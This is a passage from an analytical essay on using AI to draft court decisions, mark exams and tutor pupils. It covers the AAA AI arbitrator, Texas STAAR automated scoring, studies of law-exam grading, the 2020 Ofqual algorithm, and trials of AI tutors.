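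China uses AI in its courts on a much larger scale. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, call its adoption of AI in adjudication arguably the most advanced in the world. They mention several systems, including one in Shenzhen that uses large language models to help judges write decisions. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that bars AI from deciding in place of a judge, however advanced the technology. Judges may use AI output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the decisions. The opinion also lets users decline AI assistance.

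Lim and Akdemir argue that the same safeguards mean different things in China and in common law countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia. Common law courts think of reliability as accuracy in a particular case, which the opposing party can challenge. Chinese courts are more concerned with the reliability of the whole system, and rely on central oversight to secure it. Transparency helps the parties contest a decision in common law courts, while in China it helps supervising authorities monitor judges.

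Central oversight makes it easier to find errors repeated across many cases, such as the rejection of every lodger's claim. But it can also discourage judges from using their freedom to reject the AI's draft. If supervisors can see every departure from the draft and expect an explanation, a busy judge has a reason to sign it even when in doubt. The judge would then remain responsible for the decision while having less influence over it.

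The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write and revise its laws. A government can do this without letting AI decide lawsuits.

There seems to be no well-documented example of a state that lets an AI issue binding court judgments with no human involved. Outside the courts, states have let software make binding decisions for years. Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision if a law permits it and the matter leaves no room for discretion or judgment. Germany's Fiscal Code also allows fully automated tax assessments. Most of this software applies fixed rules to figures and would hardly count as AI today, but these laws show that a legislature can authorise software to make binding decisions without human involvement. Much of a judge's work, however, requires the kind of discretion or judgment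 that section 35a excludes.

### How much of the decision has moved?

| System | What the AI does | Public evidence | Who may refuse | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA arbitrator | Proposes a result and drafts the award | Time and cost savings, but no accuracy figure | Either party | A human arbitrator |
| California | Drafts orders and research memos | A pilot is under way | Litigants do not know about it | The judge |
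| England, Crown Court | Summarises, researches and identifies cases ready for trial | The ministry has announced controlled tests | The announcement mentions no opt-out for defendants | The judge, after a jury's verdict in most trials |
| India | Does legal research and transcribes and translates dictation | Pilots are under way | The minister mentioned no opt-out for litigants | The judge |
| China | Helps write decisions, among other tasks | Wide use, which does not establish accuracy | Users may decline assistance | The judge |

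The American Arbitration Association (AAA) limits the kinds of cases its AI can handle but lets it do most of the work in them. The English justice ministry limits the AI's work but uses it in cases that can carry a life sentence. California's courts have a tool that can draft court orders, and they may extend it to criminal cases without requiring consent, which the AAA requires even in a dispute over an unpaid plastering bill.

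None of these institutions has published a blind comparison of its system with human decision-makers. They have tested their tools or plan to, but their main justification for using them is that a human makes the decision. The AAA can also cite the parties' consent and, at least at first, the low stakes. This approach is very different from Volokh's proposal, although he also wanted to start with arbitration.

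A defender of the output argument can accept these safeguards. Low stakes limit the damage from errors that nobody has measured yet, and a human reviewer may catch some of them. Consent lets cautious people wait until others have tried the system. If these are the reasons for the safeguards, they are compatible with premise 4, and institutions should relax them as evidence of good output accumulates.

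The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also maintains, in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026), that AI lacks the professional responsibility and institutional accountability of a human arbitrator, and that human judgment gives the process its legitimacy. More accurate drafts would not supply any of this. But the AAA also has customers to win, and Quinn Emanuel quotes it as admitting that "no one is going to trust an AI arbitrator" that simply returns an answer at the press of a button. This concern about perceived legitimacy would lose its force if customers came to trust the AI. We will learn which reason matters more to the AAA only if its customers start asking for awards without a human.

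None of the systems in the table has a license, because a human adopts every binding decision. An unlicensed tool can still take over much of a decision, depending partly on its task. A dictation tool takes over almost nothing, while a tool that proposes the result could in practice decide every case the human does not examine closely.

The share of AI drafts that arbitrators change is a poor measure of how independently they decide. If they leave the AI's result alone in 96 percent of cases, the drafts may be excellent or the arbitrators may be careless. An experiment could compare two groups of 100 randomly chosen cases. In the first, arbitrators would read the file and write down their result before seeing any of the AI's analysis. In the second, they would see the draft first, as they do now. If they reached the AI's result in 80 percent of the first group and 96 percent of the second,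 the draft would have changed the result in about 16 cases out of 100, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Some of that influence would be welcome. A draft can point out a clause that the arbitrator overlooked, as a good law clerk's memo does. To find out whether most of the influence was of this kind, experts could check both sets of awards for errors without knowing which group each case came from. Fewer errors in the second group would mean that the AI had improved the arbitrators' decisions, while more would mean that arbitrators had signed mistakes they would not have made alone.

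Even if the second group had fewer errors, the parties would need to know that the draft often determines the result. The plasterer and the contractor agreed to a preliminary decision by an AI and a final one by a human, and they might accept an arrangement in which the AI's decision usually determines the human's. A litigant in Los Angeles has not had the chance to accept or refuse such an arrangement. If a court found that its judges' rulings depended this heavily on the drafts, the AI would be doing part of a judge's job without a license. To correct this, the court could have judges record their own result in every case before seeing the draft, or ask the legislature for permission to let the AI decide.

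## AI as examiner and teacher

Texas lets an AI set exam marks, although courts do not yet let one issue a judgment that no human has adopted. The state's public schools test pupils from about age eight with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), and since December 2023 an automated scoring engine has marked most of the written answers. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the engine helped to score 9.69 million reading and writing answers that spring, and that its mark was final for about 72 percent of them. Texas has therefore licensed the engine, but only narrowly, because humans still write the questions and marking rules and decide what counts as a pass.

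Texas approved the engine based on its output. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and its marks must have a similar spread to theirs. Volokh's test for judges is similar, but it measures persuasion instead of agreement.

### Measuring agreement

To validate a marking machine, an exam board has humans and the machine mark the same scripts separately, then compares the marks. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of scripts that get the same mark from both. But exact agreement treats a difference of one mark like a difference of ten. Quadratic weighted kappa gives more weight to large differences and allows for agreement by chance:

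κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of scripts that got mark *i* from the human and mark *j* from the machine. Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if the machine had assigned its marks at random. Because the weights are squared, a difference of three marks counts nine times as much as a difference of one. Kappa is 1 if every pair of marks is identical and about 0 if the machine does no better than chance.

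Many studies report the correlation between the machine's marks and the human's, which is 1 whenever the two rise exactly in line. Suppose a human gives ten scripts 42, 46, 51, 53, 54, 58, 62, 66, 70 and 78 marks, and the pass mark is 50. If a machine gives every script five marks fewer, the correlation is still 1, but the number of students who fail rises from two to five.

The difference lowers kappa only slightly. The average squared difference between the two sets of marks is 25, and it would be about 248 if the machine's marks were shuffled at random, so kappa is 1 − 25/248, or about 0.90. Most exam boards would consider that very good. Texas therefore also checks the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the two average marks divided by the marks' typical spread. Texas allows a value of up to 0.15, so the strict machine would fail with about 0.45.

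All these measures take human marks as the standard, and human examiners often disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading law exams, cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a marking guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect, while the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96. In a German mock exam where 15 or 16 examiners graded each script, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale where 4 is a pass.

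Matching one examiner is therefore a modest achievement, and a machine can do better by learning from many examiners' marks. Its marks tend towards their average, so individual quirks partly cancel out, but the faults the examiners share remain. Nagl cites evidence that examiners give higher grades to longer answers and to answers with more legal jargon, and a machine trained on those grades will probably do the same.

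### Law exams

In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary language model can grade law exams by having GPT-5 grade 205 scripts from four final exams at leading US law schools. According to Nagl, its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 without detailed guidance, and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric, a list of what earns points. One professor graded a question twice, and the two gradings were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

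As in the example of the strict machine, we cannot infer from these correlations how many students would have failed. Cope and colleagues recommend only modest uses for now, such as checking a professor's grades or giving feedback on practice exams.

Results vary widely between exams. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on German law exams. With a sample solution and a rubric, the best kappa was 0.91 in public law, the same as between human graders, but only 0.60 in criminal law. The public-law result is based on just 16 scripts, written in five hours with no books except the statutes. The 71 criminal-law scripts were take-home papers about four times as long, and the instructor had not written the rubric himself. Either difference could explain the lower score.

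An AI can miss errors for which a human examiner would fail a candidate. Nagl describes a Polish study in which one AI wrote three judgments for a professional exam and another graded them, using the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The second AI gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

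Law exams also allow more than one good answer. In a Thai study that Nagl cites, three examiners read the rules differently, and 22 of 26 AI graders gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading. None reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible. An AI that grades like the majority will score well on measures of agreement, but a student whose examiner would have taken the minority view may lose marks.

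Under German law, an examiner may not mark a defensible, well-argued answer wrong because it differs from the sample solution, or punish the same mistake twice. Suppose a student wrongly concludes that no contract exists and therefore doesn't discuss whether anyone broke it. The examiner can deduct marks for the wrong conclusion, but an AI with a checklist might also deduct marks for each missing step of the discussion. Nagl found no study that tested AI graders on such cases. Without such a study, a high kappa on ordinary scripts is weak evidence that an AI will grade unusual ones lawfully.

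Professors who use AI to grade disagree about whether they or the AI should grade first. Daniel Schwarcz, one of Cope's co-authors, told the ABA Journal that professors should grade alone and then use AI to look for discrepancies. Graves, another professor in the article, lets the AI grade first. Schwarcz's order is safer because graders are drawn towards a grade they have already seen, according to research cited by Nagl, but it saves much less time.

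### How Texas marks millions of answers

Texas turned to automated scoring after its legislature limited multiple-choice questions to 75 percent of the available points. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Officials estimated that marking everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

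The engine is not a general chatbot. It learns from answers that humans have already marked, using features such as grammar, spelling, sentence variety and meaning. It marks every answer, and then certain answers go to human scorers, who do not see its mark:

- About 10 percent of answers go to humans at random, to check the engine.
- Answers go to humans if the engine's confidence in its mark falls in the lowest tenth.
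- Some unusual answers also go to humans, for example ones with many words that the engine has not met before.

When a human marks an answer, the human's mark counts. But essays that have eight words or fewer, or that mostly copy the question or the reading passage, get zero without a human seeing them. Together these made up more than 8 percent of the essays in spring 2024.

Unlike an AI judge in an experiment, the Texas engine cannot detect when it is being tested, because it marks every answer before anyone checks its marking, and the answers checked are a random sample of real pupils' work. The sample contained more than 900,000 answers in 2024.

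On short answers in that sample, the engine gave the same mark as the human 87 percent of the time, while two humans agreed 85 percent of the time. Essays, which get up to six points for ideas and up to four for language, were harder. Depending on the year group, the engine's mark for ideas matched the human's exactly on 49 to 59 percent of essays and differed by two or more points on 7 to 13 percent. Kappa for ideas was still between 0.86 and 0.92, because most differences were small.

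The engine's marks were much less reliable on essays where its confidence was low, and kappa for ideas on those essays fell as low as 0.51. Sending them to humans therefore removes many of the engine's worst marks, but a mistake made with high confidence will reach a human only by chance or on appeal.

### Appeals and disputes

A school district can ask for a human to rescore an answer. This costs $50 unless the mark goes up, and marks cannot go down. In 2025 Dallas requested 5,420 rescores, and 35 percent of the marks went up, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Across Texas, about 28 percent of some 21,600 requests had led to a higher mark by the end of July.

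These percentages are not error rates, because districts choose the answers most likely to gain marks. They also aren't evidence that the engine is too harsh. If a second marker disagreed with half of all essay marks and gave a higher mark in half of those cases, 25 percent of requests would succeed even with a neutral engine.

The results from Dallas are harder to explain. Of about 450 third-grade tests, 85 percent received higher scores when re-marked, and nearly 40 percent gained at least four points out of ten. Either Dallas was very good at finding badly marked essays or something went wrong with that year's third-grade marking, but the figures don't show which. The state's general explanation is that people vary in how they judge writing.

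Several districts had already sued in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), arguing that unreliable scoring made it unlawful for the state to publish school ratings based on the tests. The Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals dismissed the case because the education commissioner was immune from suit unless he had broken the law, and no law specifies whether a human or a machine must mark the tests. The districts had presented only administrators who doubted the engine, which the state's experts defended. The court added that a successful rescore shows that a human and the engine disagreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

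The court's point is fair, but it also applies to the evidence for the engine, which is its agreement with humans. A pupil may have a good complaint even when neither mark is clearly right. At one Dallas high school, seven pupils went from failing to passing English after a rescore, so some of them avoided a remedial class. Their principal doubted that parents at the school, where most families have low incomes, would have risked $50 each. The district paid instead, but pupils are less well protected where the district is unwilling to pay.

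Texas has since given humans more of the marking. Since December 2025, it has automatically rescored essays by pupils who are within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A new law, House Bill 8, will require this rescoring to be done by hand from the 2027–28 school year, when a different test replaces STAAR (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*; *Overview of House Bill 8*, 2025). This is a sensible use of human time, because a one-point error matters little for most pupils but can decide whether these pupils pass.

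Texas has also had a marking scandal that did not involve the engine. In September 2026 The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 pupils had gained credit after a manual review of answers that were single words, numbers or short phrases, which the engine does not mark. Someone had to decide, for instance, whether "ferst" should count as "first".

### Pupils who write differently

An engine can agree with humans overall and still be unfair to some pupils. Texas checked seven groups, including Black, Latino and White pupils, poorer pupils and those still learning English. The engine's average marks were close to the humans' for all seven groups, and it missed a target only on one short-answer question, for boys and for English learners.

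Other systems do worse. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which used data from a California science test, warns that scoring models tend to give English learners lower marks than their knowledge deserves because these pupils express it differently. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) found that essay-scoring models penalised highly proficient writers whose first language was not English, and used a new training method to reduce this bias by 39.9 percent. A review, *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on how the prompt described the pupil's race, class and schooling.

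An exam board can prevent that last fault by not telling the machine who wrote the essay, but the writing itself still contains signs of the writer's background. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that language models pick up such signs without any label.

Human examiners have these faults too. Nagl cites studies in which German state exam grades differed by gender and by the apparent origin of the candidate's name. The Texas check compares the engine's scores with human scores, so it can't detect a bias they share. If human scorers undervalue English learners' essays and the engine reproduces their scores exactly, the difference will be zero for that group. To detect the shared bias, testers could have a fluent writer correct the language of an English learner's science answer without changing its content, then see whether the human or the engine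 gives it a higher mark.

### England's exam results in 2020

In 2020, England learned that results can look right nationally and still be unacceptable to the people who get them. The pandemic had cancelled exams, so teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Because teachers' estimates were much more generous than past results, the exam regulator, Ofqual, adjusted them with an algorithm, which was a statistical formula rather than AI in today's sense. It used a school's past results and its current students' earlier attainment to estimate the spread of grades the school should get, then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

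The national results resembled those of a normal year. But about 39 percent of A-level grades, which decide university places, were lower than the teachers' estimates. An outstanding student at a school that had never had a top grade in her subject was unlikely to get one. Very small classes kept their teachers' estimates because the algorithm needed more data, and this helped private schools, which have more such classes. After days of protest, the government dropped the algorithm and let students have their teachers' estimates if those were higher.

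The student could complain that her grade depended on what other people had done in earlier years. She had not been asked to write anything that could have changed it. An AI that reads her script avoids this objection, but England's experience is a warning that comparing averages can hide unfair marks. A marking engine could meet every national target while marking the best essays at weak schools too low and mediocre essays at strong schools too high. An exam board would find these errors only by comparing human and machine marks for each kind of school.

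### Does an essay need a reader?

In May 2025 *The New York Times* reported on a student at an American university who received an A for an anthropology essay, then found that her professor had accidentally posted an exchange with ChatGPT along with the grade. The professor had asked ChatGPT for feedback to give her. The student felt wronged despite the A, and although the professor said that the essays were read.

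She had grounds for complaint only if marking is meant to provide more than an accurate mark. She had written the essay for a teacher, and part of what students want from a university is for someone who knows the subject to take an interest in their ideas. A pupil who sits a state test has less reason to expect this, because her answer goes to a stranger who will spend a few minutes on it and never meet her. She loses little if a machine marks it equally well. The human–AI fairness gap may be larger for coursework than for standardised tests, though one student's reaction is not enough to show this.

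German law requires an examiner to personally read and evaluate each script, even in anonymous exams, and to reconsider the grade if the candidate raises a substantial objection. Nagl concludes that AI may assist examiners where credit is at stake but should not replace them. The EU's AI Act, whose duties for such systems now begin in December 2027, also requires human oversight. A more accurate AI would not by itself change either rule. Texas and Germany thus disagree about premise 4. Texas lets a machine's mark stand because it matches a human's, whereas Germany gives candidates a right to a human examiner.

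### AI tutors

An AI tutor needs no license, and its output is easier to test than a judge's because researchers can randomly assign pupils to different kinds of teaching and later see what the pupils can do.

Gregory Kestin and colleagues tested an AI tutor with 194 physics students at Harvard in 2023 and published the results in 2025. Each student took one lesson in class, with group work and help from instructors, and another at home with the tutor. They learned more than twice as much from the AI, judging by tests straight after the lessons. They typically spent 49 minutes on the AI lesson, compared with an hour in class. The researchers had designed the tutor carefully and given it worked solutions to prevent it from producing wrong ones. The trial covered only two lessons for able and motivated students, so it does not show that an AI could teach a whole course or a class of ten-year-olds.

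Practising with a standard chatbot may harm learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Pupils with a standard chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127 percent, and its users did about as well on the exam as pupils who had practised without AI.

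This result matters for premise 2 because a panel that compared the chatbot's explanations with a teacher's, or looked at the pupils' completed exercises, might well have approved the chatbot. The pupils did not realise that they had learned less. A tutor's important output is what pupils can do once the tutor has gone, which blind evaluation of the tutor's words does not measure.

A 2025 trial by Google and the education company Eedi tested AI tutoring with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. When pupils struggled with a mathematics question online, some chatted with a human tutor. Others got messages written by Google's LearnLM model, which a human tutor checked and could edit before sending. The tutors approved 76.4 percent of the messages with no changes or only tiny ones. Pupils with the AI solved 66.2 percent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent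 for those with human tutors alone.

With so few pupils, a lead of 5.5 percentage points could be partly luck. The trial also tested the AI together with the tutors who supervised it. If their edits to the other 23.6 percent of messages prevented the worst confusion, the AI alone would have done worse. A third group of pupils who received unedited messages could show how much the supervision helped, though researchers would first need good evidence that the messages were safe for children.

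AI can also coach human tutors. In a Stanford trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, an assistant called Tutor CoPilot suggested what tutors might say. Pupils whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and pupils of lower-rated tutors gained about 9 points. As with judging, AI may provide much of its benefit in teaching without replacing anyone.

### What a teacher is in charge of

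The trials of AI tutors concern a teacher's expertise, not the authority that comes with the job, which the philosopher of education R. S. Peters called being *in* authority. That authority lets a teacher tell a pupil to put away a phone, keep her in after school, decide whether she has passed, and take responsibility for her while her parents are elsewhere.

This authority comes partly from parents, who entrust their children to the school, and partly from the state, which makes education compulsory and sets limits on what schools may do. In England, for example, the Education and Inspections Act 2006 makes a school punishment lawful only if a member of staff decided on it. An AI that always chose the fairest punishment would still have no power to impose one.

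Raz's theory of authority fits children well, since a seven-year-old will usually do better by following a good teacher than by deciding for herself. But she also has to learn to decide for herself, so a good teacher gives fewer instructions as she grows up. An AI that always told pupils the best thing to do next could pass Raz's test every day and still leave them dependent on it at eighteen. The Turkish trial found a small degree of this dependence after a few practice sessions.

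Care is even harder to separate from the person who gives it. Suppose a boy who is usually cheerful comes to school silent and hungry for the third day in a row. A teacher who has known him for a year may notice, sit with him at lunch, and call the authorities if she suspects neglect. An AI could detect some of the same signs, perhaps earlier, and could write a kind message. But the boy also needs an adult who knows him, worries about him and will be there tomorrow, and a blind comparison of the teacher's and the AI's messages would not measure any of that.

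A defender of the output argument could reasonably count the boy's happiness, attendance and later life as output. If children did as well with an AI on all of these, the case for human care would be weaker. But a trial to test this would take many years, and few parents would volunteer a child for the group without human teachers. Even if the children in that group did as well, some parents would still want their child to be loved by people.

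### Schools that teach with AI

Some private schools have given software the main teaching role. At Alpha School, a chain that began in Austin, Texas, pupils spend about two hours a day learning academic subjects from software that chooses lessons according to what each pupil has mastered. They spend the afternoons on projects and practical skills. The adults, called guides, motivate and supervise pupils instead of giving lessons. David Game College in London started a similar class in September 2024, in which about 20 teenagers prepared for national exams with AI and human coaches.

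Alpha advertises that its pupils learn twice as fast as others. But its Austin campus charged about $40,000 a year in 2025, and families who can pay that and choose an experimental school differ from others in many ways. A fairer test would be to offer free places by lottery and compare the children who won places with those who didn't. Education officials have disagreed about how much proof to require. Arizona approved an online public school based on Alpha's model in December 2024, while Pennsylvania rejected one a month later, partly because the model was untested.

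In these schools, AI does only part of a teacher's job. The software explains the material and sets exercises, while adults keep order, comfort children and deal with parents. The schools' results may eventually show that children can learn mathematics without a mathematics teacher, but will provide little evidence about whether they could do without adults.

Experimenting with an AI-led school is easier to justify if the school is private, because parents can withdraw their child. Their consent is weaker if the local public school also becomes AI-led and they cannot afford another school. A child's consent carries little weight at any school, so officials have more reason to demand evidence before approving an AI-led school than before letting adults buy an AI tutor.

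### Why the answer differs from judging

| Task | What a test can compare | Who can refuse the AI | What good output leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | What pupils can later do alone | Usually the pupil or parents | Little, if the pupil has other adults |
| Marking a standardised test | The machine's marks and those of trained scorers | Usually nobody | A remedy for the individual pupil |
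| Marking essays and law exams | Marks, but several answers may be good | Depends on the institution | An examiner who considers an unexpected argument |
| Discipline and care | Children's welfare over many years | Parents who can change schools | A relationship with an adult |
| Judging | Agreement with judges or with the law, which may conflict | The parties in arbitration, but not a criminal defendant | A right to decide, and someone who answers for the decision |

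The argument that matching human output is enough to license an AI is strongest for tutoring, where the AI's output binds nobody and researchers can measure learning directly. It is also strong for standardised marking, but for different reasons. A license is easier to defend there than in court, but neither consent nor low stakes explains why, since pupils cannot refuse the Texas marking engine and a low mark can put them in a remedial class.

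One reason is that an exam board can decide in advance what counts as a good answer. It writes the rubric, trains people to apply it, and can have a panel settle hard cases. An essay deserves four points if well-trained scorers following that rubric would give it four, so their agreement comes close to defining the right mark. Posner and Saran think whether an AI is a better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is. An exam board, however, can settle the equivalent dispute for its own test by changing the rubric.

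The rubric also leaves most of the authority with people. Officials decide what pupils should know and how much they need to pass, and the engine applies those decisions. A judge, by contrast, must decide what "reasonable" means in a case the legislature did not foresee, and the answer may bind others. An examiner grading an original legal argument is closer to the judge's position, so law schools have good reason to be more cautious than Texas about automated grading.

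Mistakes in marking are also usually easier to correct than mistakes in court judgments. A human can re-mark an essay from the same text the engine read, without recalling witnesses or reopening a dispute with another party. If the test has a fixed standard, raising one pupil's mark doesn't lower anyone else's. But a correction helps only if pupils can afford to appeal and the new mark arrives in time, since a pupil who loses a university place in August gains much less from a correct grade in November.

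A personal relationship is often part of what makes teaching good. A teacher who has known a girl for three years can teach and look after her better because of it, whereas a judge who knows one of the parties that well should probably not hear the case. The lack of a personal relationship is therefore a stronger objection to an AI that looks after children than to an AI judge, even though the judge has far more power over the people in the courtroom.
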